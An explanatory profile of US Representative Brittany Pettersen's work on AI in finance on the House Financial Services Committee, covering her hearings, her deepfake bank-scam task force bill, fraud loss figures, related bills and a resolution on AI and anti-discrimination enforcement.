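# Brittany Pettersen on AI in banking and financial markets: her record on the House Financial Services Committee

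## Who is Brittany Pettersen, and what is her role in overseeing AI in finance?

Brittany Pettersen (born 1981) is a Democrat who has represented Colorado's 7th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. She sits on the House Financial Services Committee, which drafts federal law on banking, securities, insurance and housing and questions the agencies that enforce it. The committee deals with artificial intelligence (AI) because banks use it to decide who gets a loan and to catch fraud, and criminals use it to impersonate customers. Pettersen has introduced a bill on bank scams that rely on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or images that imitate a real person), and in 2024 she served on two congressional groups that studied AI.

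Before entering Congress, Pettersen served six years in the Colorado House of Representatives and four in the state Senate. According to a biography from the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders, she was the first in her family to finish high school and college, has a degree in political science, and is the first woman to hold her seat. She won it in November 2022 with about 56% of the vote, after the Democrat Ed Perlmutter retired, and was re-elected in 2024 with about 55%. Much of her legislative work has concerned housing, and a large housing act that became law in July 2026 included three bills she had championed.

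In November 2026 she won a third term with 60.7% of the vote against the Republican Tim Bennett, her best result in a race for Congress. The Cook Political Report had rated the seat "Solid Democrat" before the election, according to the Center for American Women and Politics' *Results from the June 30th Primary in Colorado* (2026). Her new term begins in January 2027. The House assigns committee seats anew in each two-year Congress, so the posts described below are from the 118th Congress (2023–2024) and the 119th (2025–2026).

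### Her seats on the committee

The committee does most of its detailed work in subcommittees, and a member's assignments largely determine which hearings she can ask questions in. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association's biography, Pettersen served on two subcommittees in the 118th Congress, one on housing and insurance and the other on national security and illicit finance, which deals with money laundering and sanctions. Neither focused on AI. The topic fit most naturally at the time under a third panel, the Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology and Inclusion, whose creation staff announced in the House Financial Services Committee's *Committee on Financial Services Organizational Meeting* (2023).

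In January 2025, Pettersen joined the Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology and Artificial Intelligence and kept her seat on the Subcommittee on Housing and Insurance. Both assignments appear in the House Financial Services Committee's *Electing Minority Members to the subcommittees of the Committee on Financial Services* (2025), a resolution from Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat. The *Committees and Caucuses* web page of the Office of Rep. Brittany Pettersen lists the same two subcommittees.

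The resolution gives her no seat on Financial Institutions, the subcommittee for banks and their supervisors, or on Capital Markets. The latter oversees the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to CREFC's *House Financial Services Committee Subcommittees, Jurisdiction, and Republican Members* (2023), a summary by a trade body for commercial property lenders. If she has said little about AI in trading, that may be partly because she seldom had the occasion. She can still question the heads of the SEC and the bank supervisors when they appear before the full committee.

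She also does not choose the subjects. Republicans held the House majority in both Congresses, and the majority party supplies the chair, who calls the hearings and decides which bills reach a markup (the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House). A Democrat on the committee can introduce any bill but cannot make the committee take it up.

### The agencies that the committee oversees

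According to *House and Senate Release Additional Committee Assignments for 118th Congress* (2023), a bulletin from the housing advocacy coalition NLIHC, the committee covers public and assisted housing as well as private finance, and its members review laws and programs of the housing department (HUD), the Federal Reserve, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Eight federal bodies matter most for AI in finance.

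| Agency | What it does |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Sets interest rates as the central bank; supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Charters and supervises national banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insures bank deposits; supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
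| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Charters and supervises federal credit unions; insures deposits at most credit unions |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates stock and bond markets, brokers and investment advisers |
| Department of the Treasury | Manages the government's money and leads federal policy on finance and sanctions |
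| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, as a bureau of the Treasury, and works against money laundering |

None of the eight agencies is solely responsible for AI. A bank that adopts a new fraud detection system may answer to the OCC for the system's soundness, to the CFPB for its treatment of customers and to FinCEN for the suspicious transactions it finds. Congress does not run any of these agencies. Its members can change the laws the agencies work under, summon officials, write to them and put public pressure on them, but a single representative cannot order a regulator to do anything.

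### What banks and markets do with AI

Lending is the use of AI in finance with the most direct effect on people's lives. A lender trains a model on its past loans to find the patterns that went with default. The model then estimates each new applicant's chance of default, and the lender uses that estimate to approve, refuse or price the loan. Lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades, but newer methods use many more pieces of data and relationships among them that are harder to explain to applicants, or even to the bank's own staff.

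Banks use AI to detect payment fraud. The software compares each transaction with the customer's usual habits and holds those that look out of place. The bank has to choose how strict to make the system, since too lax a threshold lets thieves through and too strict a one freezes honest customers' cards. Banks also use AI in customer service, through chatbots and through voice banking, which gives customers access to their accounts by telephone, sometimes by recognising their voices. A thief with a good enough imitation of a customer's voice could get into the account. Exchanges and brokers use surveillance software to search their order records for signs of manipulation, such as a trader placing large orders with the aim of cancelling them once the price has moved.

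Two older civil rights laws govern the lending decisions, whatever tool the lender uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and it entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes on grounds that include disability and having children in the household. Both laws cover mortgages. The Fair Housing Act also covers landlords' use of software to screen tenants, which is one reason Pettersen's seat on the Housing and Insurance subcommittee bears on AI.

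Neither act mentions algorithms, but both cover a refusal whether it came from a loan officer or a model. Discrimination by a model is difficult to prove, however. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still rely on data that track race closely, such as an address, and so give systematically worse results to one group (algorithmic bias), even if nobody at the bank intended it.

### Two groups that met and one that does not exist

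Three bodies with similar names come up in connection with Pettersen and AI, and their work is easy to confuse.

The AI Working Group belonged to the Financial Services Committee, which announced it on January 11, 2024. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, and Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bipartisan, 12-member group, which covered finance and housing. Both also led the digital assets subcommittee at the time. Pettersen joined the working group even though she did not sit on that subcommittee. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the group's core purpose was to educate committee members about the risks and benefits of AI, and its topics included new products, fraud prevention, compliance, supervisors' tools and the effect on the financial workforce. The Mortgage Bankers Association's biography of Pettersen calls the group a "Task Force", which is an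 example of how the confusion arises.

The House AI Task Force was larger and covered many subjects besides finance. Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created it for the whole House in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Its December 2024 report proposed no specific legislation.

The third body is a Treasury-led task force that does not exist, because Pettersen's bill to create it has not become law. Its members would be federal regulators, not members of Congress. She first introduced the bill in September 2023, some months before either of the congressional groups began, so her interest in AI-driven bank fraud predates her appointments to them.

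In her statement on joining the House AI Task Force, printed by the Colorado news site Ark Valley Voice, Pettersen gave two examples of what AI could harm: elections, through deepfakes, and banks, through "bank fraud perpetuated by high-tech scams". She said policy had to keep up so that the country could keep leading in AI while protecting its financial system. She described herself as a representative of the Financial Services Committee on the task force and said that members should understand both the benefits and the threats. In the same announcement, Jeffries spoke of Americans benefiting "in an equitable manner", but Pettersen's own statement does not address unequal treatment by lenders.

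When the task force released its report, she again began with fraud, this time together with identity theft and election integrity. The Gazette's *US House task force releases report on AI regulation* quotes her as proud to help release the document, which she called a blueprint for policies that would draw on the technology's potential "while ensuring strong guardrails and consumer protections". She warmly endorsed the report as a whole, but that doesn't make each of its 85 recommendations her own position, since the text was a compromise among 24 members of two parties.

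She was more pointed in an interview published with the same article. "I don't want a future where China's leading on AI," she said, and she argued that Congress had to produce bipartisan solutions whichever party held the majority. She expected AI to remain a priority under the Trump administration, and she conceded that a dysfunctional Congress and the election season had hindered the task force. The Gazette also reports that she and other Colorado members thought federal legislation far more effective than a "patchwork" of state measures. Colorado had passed its own law against algorithmic discrimination earlier that year. But the reporter was paraphrasing several politicians at once, and the remark does not show whether Pettersen wanted Congress to override Colorado's law or simply preferred a federal one.

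### How a hearing works, and how much a question proves

The rest of her public record on AI consists largely of hearings, and their format limits what anyone can learn from them. Witnesses submit written testimony beforehand and summarise it aloud, usually in five minutes. Members then take turns questioning them. The committee's rules for the 118th Congress apply the rules of the House to its proceedings (House Financial Services Committee, 2023), and those rules give each member five minutes for both questions and answers.

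Pettersen's junior rank on the House Financial Services Committee can limit her chance to question witnesses at full committee hearings. *Member Day* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing, lists 54 committee members, so a full round of questions would last four and a half hours. Chairs generally call on members by seniority, and Pettersen ranks 21st among the 24 Democrats. She has a better chance in her subcommittees, which have nine Democrats each. Members who run out of time can send written questions afterwards, and the witness's replies go into the printed record, where few people look for them.

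The House Financial Services Committee (2023) lists Pettersen as present at a Housing and Insurance subcommittee hearing on November 2, 2023, and the transcript of the committee's *Housing Affordability* (2023) lists her as present on December 6. These entries confirm that she sat on the subcommittee and attended both hearings, but they don't show her opinions. The November transcript also lists two representatives from outside the subcommittee as "also present", so members can sometimes attend hearings of subcommittees they don't belong to.

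A member's question at a hearing is better evidence of their views than attendance is, but it may not show which side they are on. At the Member Day hearing, which Pettersen did not attend, Troy Downing of Montana spoke for a bill to abolish the Federal Insurance Office, a small unit that monitors the insurance industry. Hill, by then the committee's chairman, asked who would represent the United States in international insurance talks if the office were abolished. An opponent could have asked this to expose a flaw in the bill, and a supporter could have asked it to give Downing a chance to fix one. The question alone doesn't show which Hill was. Downing's position is clear because he had put the abolition into a bill.

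The same caution applies to Pettersen. When she asks a regulator about AI, she probably thinks the subject is worth some of her five minutes of questioning, but the question is poor evidence of what she wants done about it. Statements she makes in her own voice before a question count for more. She commits herself to a specific text when she sponsors a bill and chooses between definite outcomes when she votes, although a member may accept one part of a bill that bundles several measures in order to pass another.

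## What has she asked and said about AI in committee hearings?

In her written *Member Day Testimony* of November 9, 2023, Pettersen told the House Financial Services Committee that she had "significant concerns regarding the use of artificial intelligence in the banking sector". Member Day is a hearing where representatives tell the committee what they want it to work on. AI was the last of her four subjects, after banking for cannabis businesses, the opioid crisis and housing, and she gave it six sentences.

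After raising her "significant concerns", Pettersen wrote that financial institutions "already are using AI to identify fraud and protect consumers". This was the only use of AI by banks that she mentioned, and she approved of it. She then described a danger from outside the banks, deepfakes, which she called "a true threat" to the security of customer accounts. She also credited the institutions with putting significant time and energy into keeping accounts safe. Quoting the "significant concerns" on their own as criticism of how banks use AI would therefore be misleading.

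She then introduced her bill with Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, to set up a federal task force that would examine AI in banking and how to protect consumers from harm. Her remarks on AI don't mention lending or discrimination, though "harm" could cover a borrower turned down because of a faulty model.

Pettersen was less specific about AI than about her other subjects. She said new home listings in Jefferson County had fallen nearly 19% in a year, and she urged the committee to take up a particular cannabis bill in the coming months. When she discussed AI, she gave no figures and no example of a customer losing money, and she described her bill without asking the committee to act on it.

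### Her question to the SEC chair

Six weeks earlier, on September 27, 2023, Pettersen had raised AI with Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. She spent the first and longer part of her turn on a looming government shutdown, according to the transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024). She said a shutdown would send nearly 4,200 SEC employees home and leave around 400 at work, and asked how that would affect American capital markets. Gensler replied that the SEC would lack the resources to oversee the markets in the short term, and that confidence in them could suffer in the longer term.

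She then turned to AI, citing an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that had spread on social media on the morning of May 22 that year. She said the stock market dipped immediately and recovered once people had confirmed that the image was fake. She called the dip "a significant decline", though the headline of the Bloomberg article she entered into the hearing record said the image "briefly spooked stocks".

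Her Member Day testimony described a different kind of deception, in which a thief imitates a bank customer to get into that person's account. A fake picture of an explosion can cost anyone who sells while prices are down, and someone who knew of the hoax in advance could profit by betting on the fall. Pettersen did not suggest that anyone had profited this way.

She told Gensler that AI could significantly affect capital markets as well as banks, and that this "needs to be addressed at every level". She said she was about to join a colleague in introducing a bill to examine AI's effect on the financial sector "and how we need to regulate this". She then asked what he recommended "that we do to address the challenges that AI poses in the future".

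In a three-sentence answer, Gensler said that AI would probably raise productivity but that deepfakes were a risk in the financial sector. "Fraud is fraud," he said, because there is usually a human behind it even when the tool is AI. He called it a real challenge but did not name any law Congress should change or any power or money the SEC needed. Pettersen yielded back without asking a follow-up question.

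The SEC's chair, Gensler, shared Pettersen's worry about deepfakes but did not tell her what to do about them. His remark that fraud is fraud suggests he thought existing law already covered someone who moves share prices with a fake picture. If so, the difficulty would be catching that person, and the SEC might need investigators more than new rules. Pettersen did not ask whether he meant this. She may have been nearly out of time, but she does not seem to have followed up in writing either. The printed hearing record lists Gensler's written answers to 17 other members and none to her.

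She also did not address the SEC's draft rule on predictive data analytics, which Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, had asked Gensler about just before her turn. The draft, still open for public comment, aimed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using software to put their own profits ahead of their customers' interests. Pettersen's question was about people who use AI to deceive the market, and it gives little idea of how she would want the SEC to treat AI that financial firms use on their own customers.

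### Later hearings, and her bill on the agenda

On December 5, 2023, less than a month after Member Day, officials from six financial regulators testified about innovation, including AI, before the digital assets subcommittee. Pettersen had not yet joined the subcommittee, but she could probably have attended, since Jim Himes of Connecticut did so without being a member. The transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Fostering Financial Innovation* (2024), does not list her among the members present or list any written questions from her.

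Her bill was on the agenda of several later hearings. The first was a full committee hearing on July 23, 2024, which had the same title as *AI Innovation Explored*, the report by the House Financial Services Committee's AI Working Group. The committee's memo for the hearing (House Financial Services Committee, 2024) listed witnesses from the Nasdaq exchange, the property website Zillow and the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, among others. Her bill was one of four proposals under discussion, according to *COO of Great Lakes Credit Union Addresses U.S. Congressional Hearing*, a page from interface.ai, which sells AI assistants to credit unions.

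Elizabeth Osborne, chief operations officer of Great Lakes Credit Union near Chicago, gave testimony directly relevant to the safety of customer accounts. She said that an AI voice assistant handled over 60% of the credit union's incoming calls during business hours without a human. Callers could use it to check a balance or transfer money between accounts. In June 2024 the credit union began letting members prove their identity by voice. Of its more than 90,000 members, 175 had enrolled, and the system had recognised their voices over 1,500 times.

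Osborne presented voice recognition as a protection against fraud but gave no figures on how well the system would detect an imitated voice. A question about this would have followed naturally from Pettersen's warning about deepfakes, but neither the memo nor the company's page records what members asked.

When the next AI hearing took place on September 18, 2025, Pettersen was on the subcommittee that held it. Congress Docket's *Unlocking the Next Generation of AI in the U.S. Financial System* (2025) lists her bill, now numbered H.R. 1734, with the hearing. The official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unlocking the Next Generation of AI in the U.S. Financial System* (2025), Serial No. 119-43, would include any questions she asked. A hearing on financial fraud held the same day has its own transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fraud in Focus* (2025).

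The bill appeared again in the House Financial Services Committee's (2025) memo for a full committee hearing on AI on December 10, 2025. The memo also included a bill from Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, that would have three federal departments draw up a strategy against the use of AI in financial crime. Republicans chaired the committee throughout, so the repeated appearance of a Democrat's bill suggests some bipartisan support, but it does not show that Pettersen spoke at any of these hearings.

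Fraud came up again on March 5, 2026, at a hearing on what banks could do about scams, held by the Subcommittee on Financial Institutions, where Pettersen has no seat. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Adam Rust Testifies Before House Financial Services Committee* (2026) put reported losses from fraud and scams at $12.5 billion. On March 26, supervisors from the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA testified. Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter, reported broad agreement among lawmakers and witnesses that regulators should keep pace with AI and other technologies without stifling innovation. That summary is poor evidence of what any one member, including Pettersen, asked or did not ask.

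### Which subjects she raised

Pettersen brought up deception with AI-made material in both the SEC exchange and the Member Day testimony. Of the two, only the exchange with Gensler covered its effect on markets, and only the testimony covered the protection of bank customers. She did not connect AI with biased lending in either. Both date from her first year in Congress, before she joined the two congressional groups on AI or the AI subcommittee, so she may have raised that link later. The committee's routine hearings on the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, would have been an obvious place to do so, including the one in June 2024 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Semi-Annual Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*, 2024).

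Her silence on AI in lending is more noticeable in her Member Day testimony than in her exchange with Gensler, whose agency does not oversee mortgages. In the testimony, she wrote at some length about people who could not find a suitable home in Colorado, which she attributed to high prices, a shortage of listings and an ageing housing stock. She asked the committee to look at federal loan limits and restrictive zoning, but did not mention whether lenders' models treated applicants fairly.

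She came closer to asking whether regulators have the capacity to deal with AI. In the same five minutes with Gensler, she warned that a shutdown would leave the SEC with too few staff to protect Americans from fraud, and then described an AI-made hoax that had moved the stock market. An agency reduced to 400 people would have had trouble finding out who was behind such a hoax, or whether anyone had traded on it. But she presented the two as separate problems and did not ask Gensler whether the SEC had enough staff and expertise to deal with AI even when the government was open.

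## What would her bill on deepfake bank scams do?

The bill that Pettersen mentioned to Gensler, the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, would create a task force of seven federal regulators and give it a year to report to Congress on AI in banking. It would not require banks to do anything. Pettersen introduced it in September 2023 as H.R. 5808, which lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. She reintroduced it on February 27, 2025 as H.R. 1734, with Mike Flood as the lead Republican and four other cosponsors, including the New York progressive Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

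### What the text requires

The bill opens with six findings, which explain its purpose but have no legal force. In the current text, U.S. Congress' *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025), the first two are that the financial sector is using AI in new ways and that banks, credit unions and their customers may benefit. The other four concern the danger to customers' accounts: many banks offer voice banking, and criminals can get recordings of people's voices and faces from social media, which they could use to make deepfakes and get into accounts.

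The Secretary of the Treasury would chair the task force. The other members would be the heads of the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB, the NCUA and FinCEN, and any of the seven members could send a deputy. The SEC would have no seat. That is a little odd, since the draft on Pettersen's website, U.S. Congress' *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2023), is dated September 27, 2023, the day she asked the SEC's chair about a fake picture that had moved the stock market.

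Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the task force would have to ask the public for comments. It would also have to consult banks and credit unions of different sizes, the vendors that supply them with AI, and AI experts. The list leaves out consumer groups, phone companies and social media companies, though the task force could consult them too. Its report, due within a year of enactment, would have five parts:

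1. how banks and credit unions protect themselves and consumers from fraud
2. standard definitions of terms such as "machine learning" and "deep fakes"
3. the risks of criminals using AI to steal data and identities and to commit fraud
4. best practices for protecting customers
5. recommendations for laws and rules, both on AI and on protecting consumers from theft and fraud

The first item is ambiguous. It covers how banks protect people "from fraud utilizing artificial intelligence", which could mean fraud committed with AI or protection that relies on AI. The fifth item is the broadest, because recommendations "for the regulation of artificial intelligence" could cover more than scams.

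The task force would close 90 days after issuing its final report. The bill gives it no budget and no power to demand records from banks.

Pettersen changed none of these provisions between 2023 and 2025. Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 2117, on June 18, 2025. The Senate text differs from the House text only in minor wording, such as using "submit" instead of "issue" for the task force's report.

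### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a woman has posted a few videos of herself talking. A thief uses AI software to copy her voice from them, calls her bank, and gives her name and some personal details stolen in a data breach. The bank's system compares the caller's voice with the sample on file and accepts it as hers. The thief then asks to move her savings to an account she has never paid before.

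The bank can run software that checks for signs of artificial speech, but voice cloning keeps improving, and a detector that works this year may not work next year. A second check that doesn't depend on the customer's voice should stop the theft. Before the money leaves, the bank asks her to approve the transfer in its app, on the phone she registered. The thief doesn't have her phone, so she sees a request she never made and refuses it. A thief who had also taken over her phone could still approve the transfer, which is a reason for banks to delay large first payments to a new recipient.

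Under Pettersen's bill, the task force could put this second check on its list of best practices, but a bank could legally ignore it. Banks might still feel some pressure to follow the list, because an OCC examiner could well ask why a bank had disregarded advice that the head of the OCC helped to write.

The same check does much less against another scam Pettersen mentions. Her office's press release, *Reps. Pettersen, Flood Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Address Bank Scams*, quotes her as saying that scammers already use AI to "impersonate loved ones". In that scam, the thief calls the customer instead of the bank, perhaps posing as a grandson who needs bail money. The customer makes the payment herself and will approve it if the app asks her to.

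The difference also affects who bears the loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a customer did not authorise, with exceptions that include wire transfers and some transfers arranged by phone with bank staff. It generally does not require a refund when a customer was tricked into sending the money herself. Pettersen's bill would not change either rule.

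### How much people lose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to its report *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Reported losses were just over $12 billion the year before. Impostors of all kinds, with or without AI, accounted for more than $3.5 billion of the 2025 losses.

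The FBI's internet crime complaint center separately recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025 from about a million complaints, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. This total overlaps with the FTC's because the center passes its complaints to the FTC's database, so adding the two would count some victims twice.

Neither total measures AI fraud. The FBI first counted it separately in its 2025 report, which listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That was about 4% of all the losses reported to the FBI. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, the advocacy group for Americans aged 50 and over. AI's true share of losses is probably higher. The FBI warned that its figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime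 stats*, and someone fooled by a good voice imitation may never learn that AI was involved.

Most victims never report a fraud to the government, so researchers also estimate the total.

| Source | Kind of figure | Year | All fraud or online crime | Known or estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Reported | 2025 | $15.9 billion | – |
| FBI | Reported | 2025 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
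| FTC | Estimated | 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | – |
| Consumer Federation of America | Estimated | 2025 | Up to $148.2 billion | $6.3 billion |

*The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, gives the Federation's overall estimate, and beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives its AI estimate. Both are about seven times the FBI's reported figures, so the AI estimate seems to use a general correction for underreporting. It is weak evidence of how much AI fraud in particular goes unreported.

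The bill's findings describe thieves breaking into accounts, but $632 million of the $893 million in the FBI's breakdown went to investment scams, iTnews reports. In a typical case, the victim sees a deepfake of a celebrity or financial expert recommending an investment and sends the money willingly. The task force could still study these scams, since its report has to cover fraud in general, but it would do so without the SEC, which polices investment fraud.

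### Is a study enough?

Pettersen argued in her press release that the bill "ensures Congress stays ahead of bad actors" while using AI's potential to strengthen the financial sector. Flood more modestly called it a "first step". Senator Jon Husted put more weight on AI as a defence, saying in his office's *Husted leads bipartisan, bicameral bill to protect Ohioans from AI-driven financial scams* (2025) that "we need to make sure we utilize AI" to prevent scams.

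AARP endorsed both bills. In its letter to the two senators, AARP (2025) called the legislation "a crucial step". Bill Sweeney, its head of government affairs, argued in Pettersen's release that the bill would reduce the threat by helping the industry and its regulators understand how AI is used. In an August 2024 AARP survey, 77% of older Americans were worried about becoming targets of AI fraud. The survey is good evidence of public concern but gives little indication of whether a task force would help.

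The case for a study is reasonable. Seven agencies share responsibility for the banks, and a small credit union may not know which of its vendor's security features matter, so a single list of best practices backed by all seven would help it. A law would also give the agencies a deadline, which they would not have if they worked together voluntarily.

Federal agencies have already done some of the work the bill calls for. In March 2024 the Treasury published a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance that covered fraud and called for a common vocabulary. In November 2024 FinCEN sent banks an alert about deepfakes with a list of warning signs. Both came out after Pettersen's first bill and before her second, yet she reintroduced the text unchanged, including its definitions. A new report could still add joint recommendations to Congress from all seven agencies, but the bill does not direct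 them to build on the earlier work.

A more serious objection is that the bill avoids saying who should pay for scam losses. That was the main dispute at the March 2026 hearing on scams, according to Legis1's *House Subcommittee Tackles Financial Fraud Hearing With Three Bills on Deck* (2026). Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican who chaired it, argued that making banks liable for payments that customers authorise by mistake "does not address the underlying root causes of scams". Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America wanted Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to scams involving wire transfers. A bank has a stronger reason to install the second check described above if it has to refund its customers than if it just receives a list of best practices. Barr's side could reply that banks would pass the cost on to customers or block more legitimate payments.

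Pettersen's bill takes neither side on a right to repayment. The task force could recommend one, but it would not have to consider it. It also would not have to find out how often cloned voices get past banks' phone systems, which is probably the most useful thing it could learn.

AARP does not seem to consider the bill sufficient either. Legis1 reports that AARP has also endorsed the National Scam Prevention Coordination Act, which would create a permanent anti-fraud office in the White House.

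### The bills that moved ahead of it

The House Financial Services Committee held a markup on May 13, 2026. FindKnowDo's *House Committee Schedules Markups of Bills on AI, Bank Fraud* (2026) lists six bills for it, and Pettersen's is not among them. Two of the six overlap with hers.

The first is the AI PLAN Act, Zach Nunn's strategy bill from the December 2025 hearing. It would have the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments report on their policies, procedures and resources for fighting such crime, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. It focuses on threats to the economy and national security, while Pettersen's bill focuses on the safety of customers' accounts. America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it 52–0, so Pettersen did not vote against it, though she may not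 have voted at all. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2026) does not list her among the sponsors.

The second is Flood's Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act, which the committee approved 52–1, according to WTFVote's *Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act of 2026*. The version Flood introduced, in U.S. Congress' *Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act of 2026* (2026), would give the bank regulators 18 months to study how banks and credit unions use AI and other technology to detect fraud. The study would have to cover measurable results, the obstacles small banks face, and how detection software interacts with consumer protection law. The regulators could then set up a voluntary pilot program to help small institutions get better tools.

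Four of the seven agencies on Pettersen's task force would conduct Flood's study, and the other three would serve as consultants. His bill is more detailed than hers on banks' defences, though its original text does not mention deepfakes or voice banking. The June 2026 version published by U.S. Congress lists Pettersen as its only additional sponsor. Her sponsorship is firm evidence that she wants regulators to examine AI as a tool against fraud as well as a cause of it.

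Two other proposals from the March hearing would change what banks can do about fraud. The TRACE Act would give banks, payment networks and financial technology firms legal protection when they share data about fraud, according to Legis1. The STOP Payments Fraud Act would give banks more freedom to hold funds when they suspect fraud, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. In the cloned voice case, shared data could help the bank spot a problem with the receiving account, and a hold could give it time to reach the real customer. Longer holds would also delay some legitimate payments.

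In the summer of 2026, the committee's Republicans endorsed Flood's and Nunn's bills in a report on fraud, apparently written without the Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *House Republicans Urge Expanded Use of AI to Combat Financial Fraud*. Both bills mainly order a study or a strategy, so Pettersen's bill can't have been held back for lacking binding duties. It was more likely held back because the majority prefers to advance its own members' bills and because Flood's covers much of the same ground.

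### Where the bill stands

H.R. 1734 had two hearings in late 2025, and PolicySoup's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* lists none since. Congress Docket's *From Principles to Policy* lists five witnesses at the second hearing, none of them from a bank or credit union. The committee has since approved the other two AI bills on that hearing's agenda.

Pettersen's bill has never reached a markup. In September 2026 PolicySoup still showed it in committee, where the House sent it on the day she introduced it. Unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks, perhaps as part of a larger bill, it will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. Its predecessor, H.R. 5808, lapsed the same way in January 2025, and Pettersen introduced the current bill eight weeks later. She has been re-elected, so she can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

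## Where does she stand on biased lending and on how regulators supervise AI?

Pettersen does not appear to have taken her own position on biased lending by AI. Her deepfake bill and Flood's bill, which she cosponsored, are both about fraud. The best evidence of her view on lending is a vote on January 22, 2026, when the committee unanimously backed a resolution that regulators must enforce existing anti-discrimination laws as financial firms adopt AI.

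Legilist's *HRES 1007* gives the result as 54–0 without naming the voters. A roll-call sheet from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) for a different vote that day lists exactly 54 members, including Pettersen, so she must have voted yes.

Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, and Stephen Lynch introduced the resolution, *H. Res. 1007* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its text lists two later sponsors, neither of them Pettersen. The resolution is nonbinding and only expresses the opinion of the House. Of its eleven points, only the third addresses bias: the committee "must ensure regulators apply and enforce existing laws, including anti-discrimination laws". Under another, regulators should have the right "focus and tools" to oversee new products. Other points favor lighter regulation, and would have the committee protect small firms from heavy rules and support regulators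 in considering how new rules could hinder innovation before writing them.

An earlier draft would have been harder for many Democrats to support. That draft, the House Financial Services Committee's *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2025), dated December 3, called regulatory sandboxes "an important policy tool" and left it to markets to determine the best uses of AI. Regulatory sandboxes, or innovation labs, let firms test a product under a regulator's supervision with some relief from rules or enforcement. The sponsors dropped both passages and added the words "pro-consumer" and "pro-investor". Pettersen therefore voted for enforcing current law, and her vote doesn't show what she thinks of sandboxes.

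### What the two AI groups reported

Several of the resolution's points repeat, almost word for word, a staff report that the House Financial Services Committee published in July 2024. The report summarises six roundtables held by the AI Working Group, to which Pettersen belonged. Her membership is weaker evidence of her views than her vote, because committee staff wrote the report and its recommendations, and she may not have agreed with every line.

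Regulators told members that firms using AI in lending must still obey anti-discrimination laws. CFPB officials said that a lender that cannot explain why its AI turned someone down is violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that many companies had already built their systems to give explanations. Some regulators wanted no new legislation, some thought it could help, and some expected gaps in the law to appear as AI spread.

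Outside vendors came up because most small banks cannot build their own models. One regulator was particularly worried about what happens to customers' data when a small firm relies on a vendor's AI. Federal Reserve officials warned of a "monoculture of models", in which many institutions depend on the same few suppliers. An error in a shared model could weaken many banks at once. It could also hurt borrowers, because a model that wrongly rejects an applicant at one bank would also reject them at others that use it.

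Several regulators said their budgets made it hard to hire people with technical backgrounds, and HUD officials said a lack of money limited both their oversight of AI and their use of it. The CFPB was building teams of data scientists and other specialists.

The staff drew six conclusions, none of which recommended a specific new rule on lending models. They wanted the committee to lead on AI in finance and housing, to make sure regulators enforce existing laws and look for gaps, and to see that regulators have adequate tools. They also wanted it to keep considering reform of data privacy law, to study AI's effect on jobs, and to keep the United States ahead in AI.

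In their account of the sessions with regulators, the staff report members' concerns without naming the members, so Pettersen's own contribution is hard to identify. One member thought an SEC proposal was too broad, and another asked about liability when an AI model fails, but it is unclear whether Pettersen was either of them.

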